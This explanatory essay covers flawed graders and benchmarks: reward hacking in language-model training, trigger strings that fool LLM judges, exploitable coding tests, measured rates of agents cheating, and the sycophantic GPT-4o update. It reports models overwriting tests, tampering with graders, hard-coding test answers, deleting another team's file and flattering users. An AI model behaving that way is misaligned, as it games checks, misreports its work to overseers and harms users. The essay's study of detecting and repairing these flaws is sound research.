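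Occasionally using a perfect grader helped, but how much depended on the trigger. Using it once every ten steps made most plateaus temporary, so learning was only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These patterns held across three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the task was simple arithmetic, and the researchers chose the triggers themselves.

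### Graders that failed in training

Language models that act as graders have natural triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that some of these graders approve a response that is only a colon or an empty opening such as "Thought Process:". When they trained a model against a grader with this weakness, nearly all of the model's outputs became that opening. In half of Li and colleagues' ten runs on maths problems, the models similarly ended up giving mostly empty responses that the grader accepted.

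Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the same coding exercises with two different language models as judges, which predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 from running the tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the best score was 0.704, and the score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's marks kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, so false negatives can't explain the difference. The smaller judge accepted more incorrect results, but Plesner and colleagues didn't establish whether the model had found a trigger, and they did only one training run with each judge.

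Measured error rates wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model grading MATH-500 had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, which gives a J of 0.50. Training would be slower but still work if those errors were random, but it could fail completely if a lone colon triggered them.

Graders that are programs can fail this way too. Helff and colleagues, also in the survey, asked models to infer a general rule from examples, but their checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels. The models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. From about step 250, the reward kept rising while the true score stalled.

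### Does training reach the flaw?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward changes a model only through what the model does in training. If a reward function would give an absurdly high score to something the model never does, that score has no effect on what the model learns. On this view, finding an input that fools a grader does not by itself show that training on that grader will go wrong.

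The experiments with graders support this. In the model of Rad and colleagues, an answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Similarly, *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) argues that a wrong answer key can influence training only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer. Egashira and colleagues also used the "python" grader to train a version of Qwen that already followed instructions. The model never wrote "python", so the planted error never occurred, and training went as well as with a perfect grader.

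One reply is that training can find a flaw even if its probability is small, because the model samples its answers at random. Egashira and colleagues' runs each generated 256 answers at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. An answer that keeps a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about 13 times in such a run, and each appearance could make it more common. But the string from the last section would take 10⁵⁸² samples to find, so in practice training won't find it.

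Which exploits a model can find also depends on its earlier training. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could earn reward by overwriting the tests. Only two of eight models learned to do this from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained six models on example solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those solutions contained the trick. Two of the six began using it within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. In another study in the survey, a model tried to tamper with the grader early on, failed and stopped, but later tried again and succeeded. A short training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a longer one will also be free of it.

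Turner's argument is also about training, so it is less reassuring when a system searches for high-scoring answers after training. For example, best-of-n sampling can select an answer that training never reinforced.

However, reaching a flaw isn't always enough to cause harm. "Let me verify" appeared in one answer in 17 at the start of training, and training still went well. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found a natural example in MBPP, which has about three tests per exercise and lets many wrong programs pass. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 exercises, with the same settings and five runs each. One set was rewarded using the original tests, and the other using about a hundred extra tests per exercise.

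The training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. But on new exercises, the models trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 points better, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75. False positives, here meaning answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, made up 14.5% of the rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and found that about 48% were wrong programs. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or in how they were run.

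These errors were systematic, since the same wrong program passed every time, and the models produced them from the first step. Zhang suggests they didn't spread because right and wrong programs that pass in the same group get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong ones. In some groups every passing program was wrong, so training did reinforce errors, but the errors varied. For the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. They probably had no common feature that, like the word "python", a model could learn on one exercise and use on the next.

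Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that the weak tests left existing errors uncorrected rather than teaching new ones. A check before training could therefore predict where false positives would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded answers during training.

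Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted 400 steps. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth in false positives either, though for one of them the test could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points. The exercises were also short, which left little room for a trick that works on every exercise.

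## When does a flawed test item discredit a benchmark?

Zhang used MBPP's weak tests as a reward, but MBPP began as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. A benchmark also becomes a target when developers chase a high score, for publicity or because they train on similar tasks. A flawed item matters for measurement if it changes the scores or ranking of the models people actually test, and it matters for a target if it reveals a way to score well without doing the task.

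### When 5% of the answers are wrong

Suppose a benchmark consists of yes/no questions, and a random 5% of the answers in its key are the wrong way round. A model with true accuracy *a* then has an expected score of

0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*) = 0.05 + 0.9*a*.

A model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 77%. The better model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 9, and even a perfect model scores only 95%. (Random grading errors in training follow the same formula, with a J of 0.9.) The distortion is greatest near the top. A model with 99% accuracy is marked wrong on 5.9% of the questions, but more than four fifths of those marks are due to errors in the key.

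A benchmark can rank two models in the wrong order if one tends to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answer key. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and model X is right 90% of the time on every kind of question. Model Y is right on 88% of the questions with correct keys but only 20% of those with wrong keys. Y's true accuracy is 84.6%, but it scores 87.6%, while X scores 86%.

If a share e of the keys is wrong, a model's score differs from its true accuracy by e(1 − 2t), where t is its true accuracy on the questions with wrong keys. This difference lies between −e and e, so wrong keys can reverse the order of two models only if their true accuracies differ by less than 2e. This limit is 10 percentage points when 5% of the keys are wrong, and 0.4 points, or two questions, when a 500-question test has one wrong key.

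### Label errors in image tests

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used software to flag suspicious labels, then had five online workers check each one, or only a sample of them for the two largest sets. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. They estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to 10% in a set of quick sketches.

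Correcting the label errors in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But when Northcutt and colleagues ranked the models only on photographs whose wrong labels they could correct, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. One explanation is that the larger networks had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, as model Y did.

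The way they found the errors may have exaggerated this reversal. They flagged photographs using ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and counted a label as correctable only if the workers agreed with the software's guess. This probably favoured networks that resemble ResNet-50, which rose to second place.

These photographs made up only 2.9% of the test, too few to change the overall ranking much. If they made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels but still less accurate on the original ones.

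### One-sentence counterexamples to BLEU

Translation researchers had a similar dispute about BLEU, an automatic score that Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. BLEU compares a machine translation with one or more human reference translations. It calculates the share of the machine translation's single words that also appear in a reference, does the same for its two-, three- and four-word phrases, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference.

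Suppose the reference is "the committee did not approve the plan on Monday". One system writes "the committee did approve the plan on Monday", which reverses the meaning. The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word phrases that appear in the reference are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5. The penalty for being one word short multiplies the score by 0.88, giving 0.61 out of 1. Another system writes "on Monday the panel rejected the proposal", which is a good translation, but it scores 0 because it has no three-word phrase in common with the reference.

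Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn made this kind of criticism in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). They showed that one can often cut a translation into pieces and shuffle them in thousands of ways without lowering its BLEU score.

Defenders of BLEU usually reply that Papineni and colleagues designed it for whole collections of text, where errors on single sentences should average out. If the errors are unrelated to which system wrote the sentence, they do average out, and a metric that is almost useless for judging one sentence can still be reliable for choosing between systems. Suppose the better of two systems scores 0.1 higher on average, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1 across sentences. The better system then scores higher on a single sentence about 54% of the time, but its average over 1,000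 sentences is higher about 99.9% of the time.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same kind of system. Callison-Burch and colleagues also gave an example of this from a 2005 US government evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation. Human judges ranked one entry first, but its BLEU score placed it sixth. English speakers had edited that entry by hand, while its rivals were statistical systems, most of them tuned to raise their BLEU scores. This misranking is better evidence against BLEU than any number of shuffled sentences, because BLEU was meant to rank systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that researchers could still use it to compare similar systems or successive versions of one system.

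Later work broadly supports that conclusion. In 2018, Ehud Reiter reviewed 284 published correlations between BLEU and human judgements and found that they supported using BLEU to evaluate translation systems but not individual texts. In 2020, Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn showed that even the correlations for systems could mislead. A few very bad systems, which any metric would rank last, could make a metric look much better at telling good systems apart than it was.

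### A repair that changed the ranking

Tests for code can have the same weakness as an answer key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bug reports and change requests in Python projects. A model writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and passes if the project's tests pass. The people who wrote those tests meant to check one particular patch, not to catch every wrong one. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems, which found that 7.8% of their passing patches were wrong.

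In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found many more after writing stronger tests. One task required passwords to be converted to text, but the original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. Across the top 30 systems, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, or 19.8%. The table shows the four systems that led under the original tests.

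| System | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |

The order of the four systems changed easily because their scores had been within two points of each other and fell by different amounts. An earlier repair, UTBoost, had strengthened the tests for only 10 tasks. It lowered these four scores by 0.6 to 1.2 points and did not change the top two.

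Some of the rejected patches may be correct. When Zhang checked programs that failed the extra MBPP tests, only about half were wrong. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening tests that rejected valid alternatives to the reference fix, but they used language models to identify those alternatives. The true share of wrong patches could therefore be lower than 19.8%, and the new ranking may also be wrong.

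### Passing without doing the task

The wrong patches came from systems that were trying to fix the bugs. Some other published counterexamples are strategies that apply one rule to every case, as the strategy of never forecasting a tornado does. They test whether a benchmark is safe to use as a target.

The simplest strategy, doing nothing, passes some tasks in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents partly by checking whether the company's database ends up in the right state. In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The database stays unchanged whether the agent refuses or ignores the customer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

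The refund task alone shows only that one item doesn't distinguish a good agent from an idle one. The 38% measures how much an agent can gain by doing nothing across the whole airline test. An agent that can't tell which tasks require no change gains by doing nothing whenever its chance of handling a task correctly is below 38%.

The idle agent does even better relative to other agents when the benchmark measures reliability by counting only tasks that an agent completes in all of several attempts. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task succeeds in all four attempts at a task only 24% of the time. The idle agent still scores 38% because it does the same thing each time.

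*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes an equally simple strategy for benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. A "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every instruction had an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after the benchmark's correction for answer length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

This result shows that a high AlpacaEval score can't prove that an unknown model is good, especially if its developer would benefit from the publicity. A larger sample of questions wouldn't help, because the same fixed response keeps winning. The result doesn't show that AlpacaEval ranked ordinary chatbots wrongly, because no ordinary chatbot gives one fixed response to everything.

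### Attacks on coding benchmarks

Exploiting most flaws in coding benchmarks requires a different trick for each task. Rajan asked a language model to write wrong patches that would pass, and at first reported success on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or about 28.5%, in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats this figure. But Rajan later found that on three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were the correct fix, which lowers the rate to 22.4%.

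That rate counts any patch that passes but behaves differently from the reference fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers it to 8.2%. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found patches that passed but behaved differently on 28 of the tasks in a single run, but it had seen part of the reference fix, which a model taking the test would not see. Without seeing any of the fix, its success rate was 32.0%.

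Rajan also asked whether these weaknesses had raised models' scores. In the first version of the audit, 134 submissions passed the 14 flagged tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But tasks flagged at random produced a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three mistakes reduced the gap to 7.6 points. The tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could exploit had a gap of 28.6 points, but mostly because models could pass the tests for those tasks at all. After pooling three runs to allow for this, Rajan concluded that weak tests had a real but modest effect.

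Newer benchmarks vary widely in how many of their tasks can be exploited. With one attempt per task in most settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found an exploit on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE 1.1 and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. One exploit replaced a program for rewriting search queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. For each exploit, Rajan added a test or changed the grader, then checked that the exploit failed and the reference fix still passed.

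That check matters because repairs are often faulty. In Rajan's earlier attempt to repair SWE-bench Verified, a language model wrote the new tests, and the reference fix failed 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result. Adding them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Another language model rated 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as fixed, but running the code confirmed only one.

### Who takes the test

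A benchmark can have exploits that models rarely use. On DeepSWE 1.1, where 8% of tasks had an exploit, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. This count is conservative because three language-model reviews all had to find a patch wrong. Another audit of the same benchmark, with different models and a different rule, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts.

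Some models cheat far more than others. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

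A difference this large could easily reverse a ranking. Suppose that cheating always passes, and that on tasks they can't solve, one model cheats at the lowest of these rates and another at the highest. If the first can solve 60% of the tasks and the second 45%, they score 60.3% and 79.5% respectively. The same flaw would make little difference between two models that both rarely cheat.

However, Gray Swan's rates don't directly measure how much scores are inflated, because its definition of cheating includes more than fooling a grader. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using.

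The rates also depend on the test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted attempts to break the rules in its cybersecurity tests, such as searching the internet for a solution. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates for five models, ranging only from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI treats such rates as lower bounds because the language model that looked for cheating could have missed some. Its staff also check runs by hand so that cheating doesn't affect the published scores.

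The same model can behave differently depending on what it has seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

The effect carried over to a new problem, where the agents had no earlier work to copy. Of the agents that had previously seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. So when agents share their work, one exploitable item can raise the rate of cheating on the rest of the benchmark.

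## When is a good average no defence against a bad case?

A good average is no defence of a score against a bad case if the average leaves out something the designer needs, covers the wrong cases, comes from a sample that missed a rare disaster, or isn't what the forecaster is trying to maximise.

### Right on average and absurd every time

An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over all the samples one might draw equals the true value. Suppose a help line gets m calls an hour on average, at random times, so that the number of calls in an hour follows a Poisson distribution. We count the calls in one hour and want to estimate the chance that the next two hours bring none, which is e^(−2m). If d(x) is our estimate after x calls, it is unbiased only if

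Σ d(x) e^(−m) mˣ/x! = e^(−2m)

for every m. Multiplying both sides by e^m leaves e^(−m) on the right, which is the series Σ (−1)ˣ mˣ/x!. The two series can agree for every m only if they match term by term, so d(x) has to be (−1)ˣ.

The only unbiased estimate is therefore 1 after an even number of calls and −1 after an odd number. Hardy, in *An Illuminating Counterexample*, notes that we would have to call the silence certain after 200 calls and report a probability of −1 after 3. He recommends e^(−2X), where X is the count. This estimate is badly biased. If m is 1, the true chance is 0.135 and the estimate averages 0.42. But its mean squared error is 0.28, compared with 0.98 for the unbiased one. For three silent hours, the unbiased estimate is (−2)ˣ, so counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the even stranger values 1, −2, 4 and −8. *Maximum likelihood estimators uniformly minimize distribution variance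 among distribution unbiased estimators* (2015) gives this example, which it takes from the statistician Erich Lehmann.

Those estimates are sensible when nobody calls, but the unbiased estimate in Hardy's second example is absurd whatever the data. A light source is somewhere in a disk of radius 1, and a dart that lands at random in the disk casts a shadow at a point X on the edge. The shadow tends to fall on the side away from the light, and its average position is −μ/2, where μ is the position of the light. The unbiased estimate of μ is therefore −2X, which is always a full radius outside the disk. If the light is equally likely to be anywhere in the disk, this estimate has a mean squared error of 3.5. Always guessing the centre has an error of 0.5, and Hardy's preferred estimate, −X/4, has an error of 0.44.

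The best-known example of this kind is a story about elephants that Basu (1971) told in *The Circus Example* to criticise survey methods. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but would like to weigh only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, who is about average, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this method is biased, so they agree to choose an elephant at random, with a 99% chance of choosing Sambo and a 1 in 4,900 chance of choosing each of the others. The standard unbiased method, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, estimates the total by dividing the measured weight by the chance of choosing that elephant.

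Suppose that every elephant weighs 5 tonnes, so the herd weighs 250. If they choose Sambo, the estimate for the whole herd is 5.05 tonnes. If they choose any other elephant, it is 24,500 tonnes. The average is

0.99 × 5.05 + 0.01 × 24,500 = 250,

which is exactly right, though the estimate is wildly wrong in every possible sample. The owner's own plan would have given 250 tonnes every time. In Basu's story, the statistician loses his job.

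The theorems hold in all these examples, since being unbiased only means that the errors cancel on average, and they do. But someone who asks only for an unbiased estimate has left out the requirement that it usually be close to the truth, or at least possible. One estimate of −1 is enough to show this, because −1 can't be a probability whatever m is. Similarly, strict propriety alone didn't rule out the score that was almost entirely about squirrels.

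The missing criterion matters less with more data. If we count calls for n hours instead of one, the unbiased estimate is (1 − 2/n)^T, where T is the total number of calls. With ten hours this is 0.8^T, which lies between 0 and 1 and is a reasonable estimate.

The elephant estimate can also be repaired. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, describe how the statistician Jaroslav Hájek replied by suggesting the use of the owner's old records. If the herd used to weigh 240 tonnes and the chosen elephant has grown from 7 tonnes to 7.3, the estimate is 240 × 7.3/7, or about 250. The chance of choosing that elephant cancels out. Datta and Polson also simulated a less extreme problem, in which some observations were much more likely to be missing than others. The mean squared error of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator was between 1.6 and 4.3 times that of a simpler version of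 Hájek's. A Bayesian estimator did better still, but it became biased when the chance of seeing an observation was related to its value, so a designer can't simply ignore bias.

### An average over the wrong cases

Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of pairs of answers correctly. Its accuracy could be 97% for the 95% of users who write in standard English and 57% for the 5% who write in a dialect, which is barely better than a coin toss. A dialect speaker who complains about a badly ranked pair has a real grievance, and citing the overall 95% doesn't address it.

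But her one pair doesn't establish the 57% either, since the model also gets 3% of other users' pairs wrong. To support her complaint, she would need the average for people who write as she does. Her case is a good reason to calculate that average, especially if nobody has.

The population can also change after the test. If the same model launches in a region where half the users write in the dialect, its accuracy falls to 77%. Optimisation shifts the population too, towards whatever the reward overrates. In all these examples, the original average was correct for the cases it covered, but anyone who relies on it has to show that those are the cases that matter now.

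### Rare and severe harm

Many measured averages leave out rare disasters, as critics sometimes say, but expected value accounts for them if the calculation includes the harm they cause. Suppose an update to a chatbot makes an ordinary conversation better by an amount worth one cent, but one conversation in 100,000 leads to harm we value at $5,000. The harm lowers the expected value of a conversation by five cents, so the update is worth −4 cents per conversation and shouldn't go out.

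A trial would probably suggest the opposite. There is a 90% chance that the harm never occurs in 10,000 conversations. If it doesn't occur, the measured average is one cent above the old version's. Basu's estimator has the same weakness, because its average is correct only due to an enormous value that 99% of samples don't contain.

A larger trial would fix this only if it measured the harm. If the trial counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a conversation that ruins someone's life adds at most one thumbs-down, and the user may even have liked it. The update would then still have the higher average rating, however many people took part.

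Some critics will object to the $5,000 itself, or to any price, because they think no number of slightly better conversations makes up for a death. They are objecting to adding up benefits and harms, and more careful measurement won't answer that objection. A designer who agrees with them should set a limit on the chance of severe harm and maximise the average within that limit.

How much a single severe case proves depends on where it came from. Suppose the limit is one severe case per million conversations. If the system meets that limit, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of containing a severe case, so finding one is strong evidence that the true rate is higher. But if a service has 500 million conversations a week, a rate of one in a million produces about 500 severe cases a week, and a journalist who finds one of them has learned almost nothing about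 the rate. The company may still owe something to the people harmed, even if the system is within its limit.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in someone who wants to maximize their expected score. Contestants competing for a prize often have a different goal, and so do people who dislike risk, even when their pay rises linearly with their score.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80% and will receive $100 × (1 − squared loss). If she reports 80%, she gets $96 if it rains and $36 if it doesn't, which averages $84. If she reports 74%, she gets $93.24 or $45.24, which averages $83.64. Reporting 74% lowers her average by 36 cents but gets her $9.24 more in the bad case, when it doesn't rain.

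Whether she takes that trade depends on how she values money. A common model of risk aversion assumes that people maximise the average of the square root of their pay, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. The average square root is 9.04 for the honest report and 9.07 for 74%, so she shades her report. More generally, if her belief is q and u′ is the value to her of one more dollar, her best report r satisfies

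r/(1 − r) = q/(1 − q) × u′(pay if it rains)/u′(pay if dry).

If an extra dollar is always worth the same to her, the last fraction is 1 and she reports q. If she is risk-averse and thinks rain is more likely than not, an extra dollar is worth less to her when it rains, because she earns more then, and this pulls her report towards 50%. With square-root utility, her best report is 73.7%.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, remedy this by fixing the prize and letting the score determine the chance of winning it. The same forecaster then has a 96% chance of winning if it rains and a 36% chance if it doesn't, or 84% overall, and every other report gives her a lower overall chance. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, her attitude to risk no longer matters, as long as she prefers a higher chance of winning.

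Early experiments supported this. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, told 120 people how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red and asked them for the chance of drawing a red one. When the chance wasn't 50%, risk-averse people's answers were off by an average of 15 percentage points under the ordinary quadratic rule and 9 under the lottery version. Their answers were also closer to 50% under the ordinary rule. The choice of rule made no significant difference for the other participants. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, also found evidence that lottery tickets make people behave as if they were risk-neutral.

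Results were worse in a later experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), reported in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn, then asked them to report that chance. All the students had read that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning $8. Those who also saw the exact winning chances for each possible report answered falsely 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true chance wasn't 50%, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%, and most of the false answers from students who saw the winning chances lay between the truth and 50%.

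The payoffs probably explain this pull towards the centre. For a student who believes one urn is 80% likely, reporting 70% instead of 80% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the less likely urn comes up, and lowers the overall chance only from 84% to 83%. Risk aversion doesn't explain the pull, because students' attitudes to risk didn't predict it. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the pull, but students still gave false answers 32.5% of the time.

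This distortion can change what a study finds. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition without showing the payoffs, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original. The gap disappeared when they showed the payoffs.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre in the original data. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the lottery rule with asking people for their beliefs and paying nothing for accuracy. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their work, the lottery rule led to systematically larger errors, even among people good with numbers.

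The theorem holds, but experiments are needed to show whether people respond to a rule as the theorem assumes. One student who reports 70% instead of 80% may be careless, but hundreds of reports biased in the same direction, and less biased when the experimenters hide the payoffs, are evidence about the rule. This argument applies mainly to people, because standard language model training is designed to raise the model's average reward.

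### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

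Before the launch, the model did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to follow the numbers over the testers' impressions. It completed the launch on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that the model was behaving badly, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

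Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report syndicated in Khaleej Times, says a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

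The trial found that users preferred the model, and the testers' cases did not contradict that. They were evidence that users' approval was the wrong thing to measure, as with the estimates that were unbiased but absurd. The trial may also have covered the wrong period. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. And the trial was poorly suited to finding rare harm among 500 million weekly users. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the New York Times saying that the company "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded records on sycophancy and other matters from OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

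The testers' impressions differed from ordinary noise in several ways. More than one experienced tester had them, and they concerned the model's general manner, which shows up in most conversations, rather than one odd answer. They also had a plausible cause, since the update rewarded approval and people tend to approve of agreement. Before anyone tried the model, OpenAI could have identified agreement as a likely way to exploit the reward.

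Most importantly, the good numbers were very little evidence about sycophancy, because OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and that testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a faulty update as about a sound one. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. A successful user trial should lower that figure only if faulty updates are less likely than sound ones to succeed in trials, and a flattering model is probably more likely to succeed.

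Hindsight makes it easy to judge the decision too harshly. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, notes that odd models are common during development and that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky when there are hundreds of other signals. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happened often, their unease was weak grounds for cancelling the launch, but it was still a good reason to delay it long enough to test for flattery. OpenAI has since said that it will add such tests and will block a launch on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good.

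## How can one test whether a bad case is an incentive flaw?

OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong, but the launch process had no test for it. A critic who has found one bad case can usually run a few fairly easy checks to find out whether the grader rewards the wrong behaviour.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 Python exercises with three tests each. A program earns 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. One exercise asks for the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. A critic finds a program that always divides the sum by the length. It crashes on an empty list, but it passes because none of the three tests uses one.

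The critic should first confirm that the program is wrong. When Rajan asked a language model for wrong patches without showing it the reference fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed matched that fix. Here the exercise mentions the empty list, so the program is certainly wrong.

### From a case to a strategy

The next step is to say which claim the case is meant to refute. If the developer claimed that only correct programs pass, the case refutes that claim. If the developer claimed that 95% of passing programs are correct, the critic needs a random sample of passing programs. The remaining steps apply to the claim that a model earns the most reward by writing correct programs.

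That claim is about behaviour, so the critic has to restate the case as a strategy a model could repeat. Submitting this program for every exercise would earn 1 point out of 500. A more promising strategy is to write code for ordinary inputs and skip the unusual ones that an exercise mentions.

Some wrong answers are stronger signs of a strategy than others. One of the wrong patches Rajan found checked whether particular test functions were running, and another detected the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. Either trick could work on other tasks. A third patch loaded only 400 of the 589 modules it should have, which looks like ordinary unfinished work.

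### Does the strategy pay?

Suppose every exercise mentions some unusual input. Careful programs handle it and pass 70% of the time. Careless programs skip it, so they have less code to get wrong. They pass 74% of the time if the tests leave out unusual inputs, but always fail if the tests include them. If a share s of the exercises has tests that include them, careless programs have an expected reward of

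0.74(1 − s),

which is above 0.70 only if s is below 5.4%. So carelessness pays as a general habit only if at most 27 of the 500 exercises test unusual inputs. If 200 of them do, careless programs earn 0.44 on average, and the critic has found a weak set of tests but not an incentive flaw.

The answer changes if the model can see the tests. It could then be careless only on the other 300 exercises, which would raise its expected reward from 0.70 to 0.72 while its share of correct programs fell from at most 70% to at most 28%. The reward function can therefore be exploited, even though the gain in reward is small.

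### Keeping the trigger and varying the rest

The critic can estimate s by keeping the suspected trigger (missing code for unusual inputs) and changing everything else. For example, the critic can take correct programs for 100 other exercises, delete the code that handles unusual inputs, and run each exercise's original tests. If about 60 programs still pass, the trigger works on many exercises. If only two or three pass, the first case was an isolated gap. As a control, the critic can plant a different error in the correct versions of the same programs, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. If those programs pass just as often, the tests are weak in general, not just at catching the missing code.

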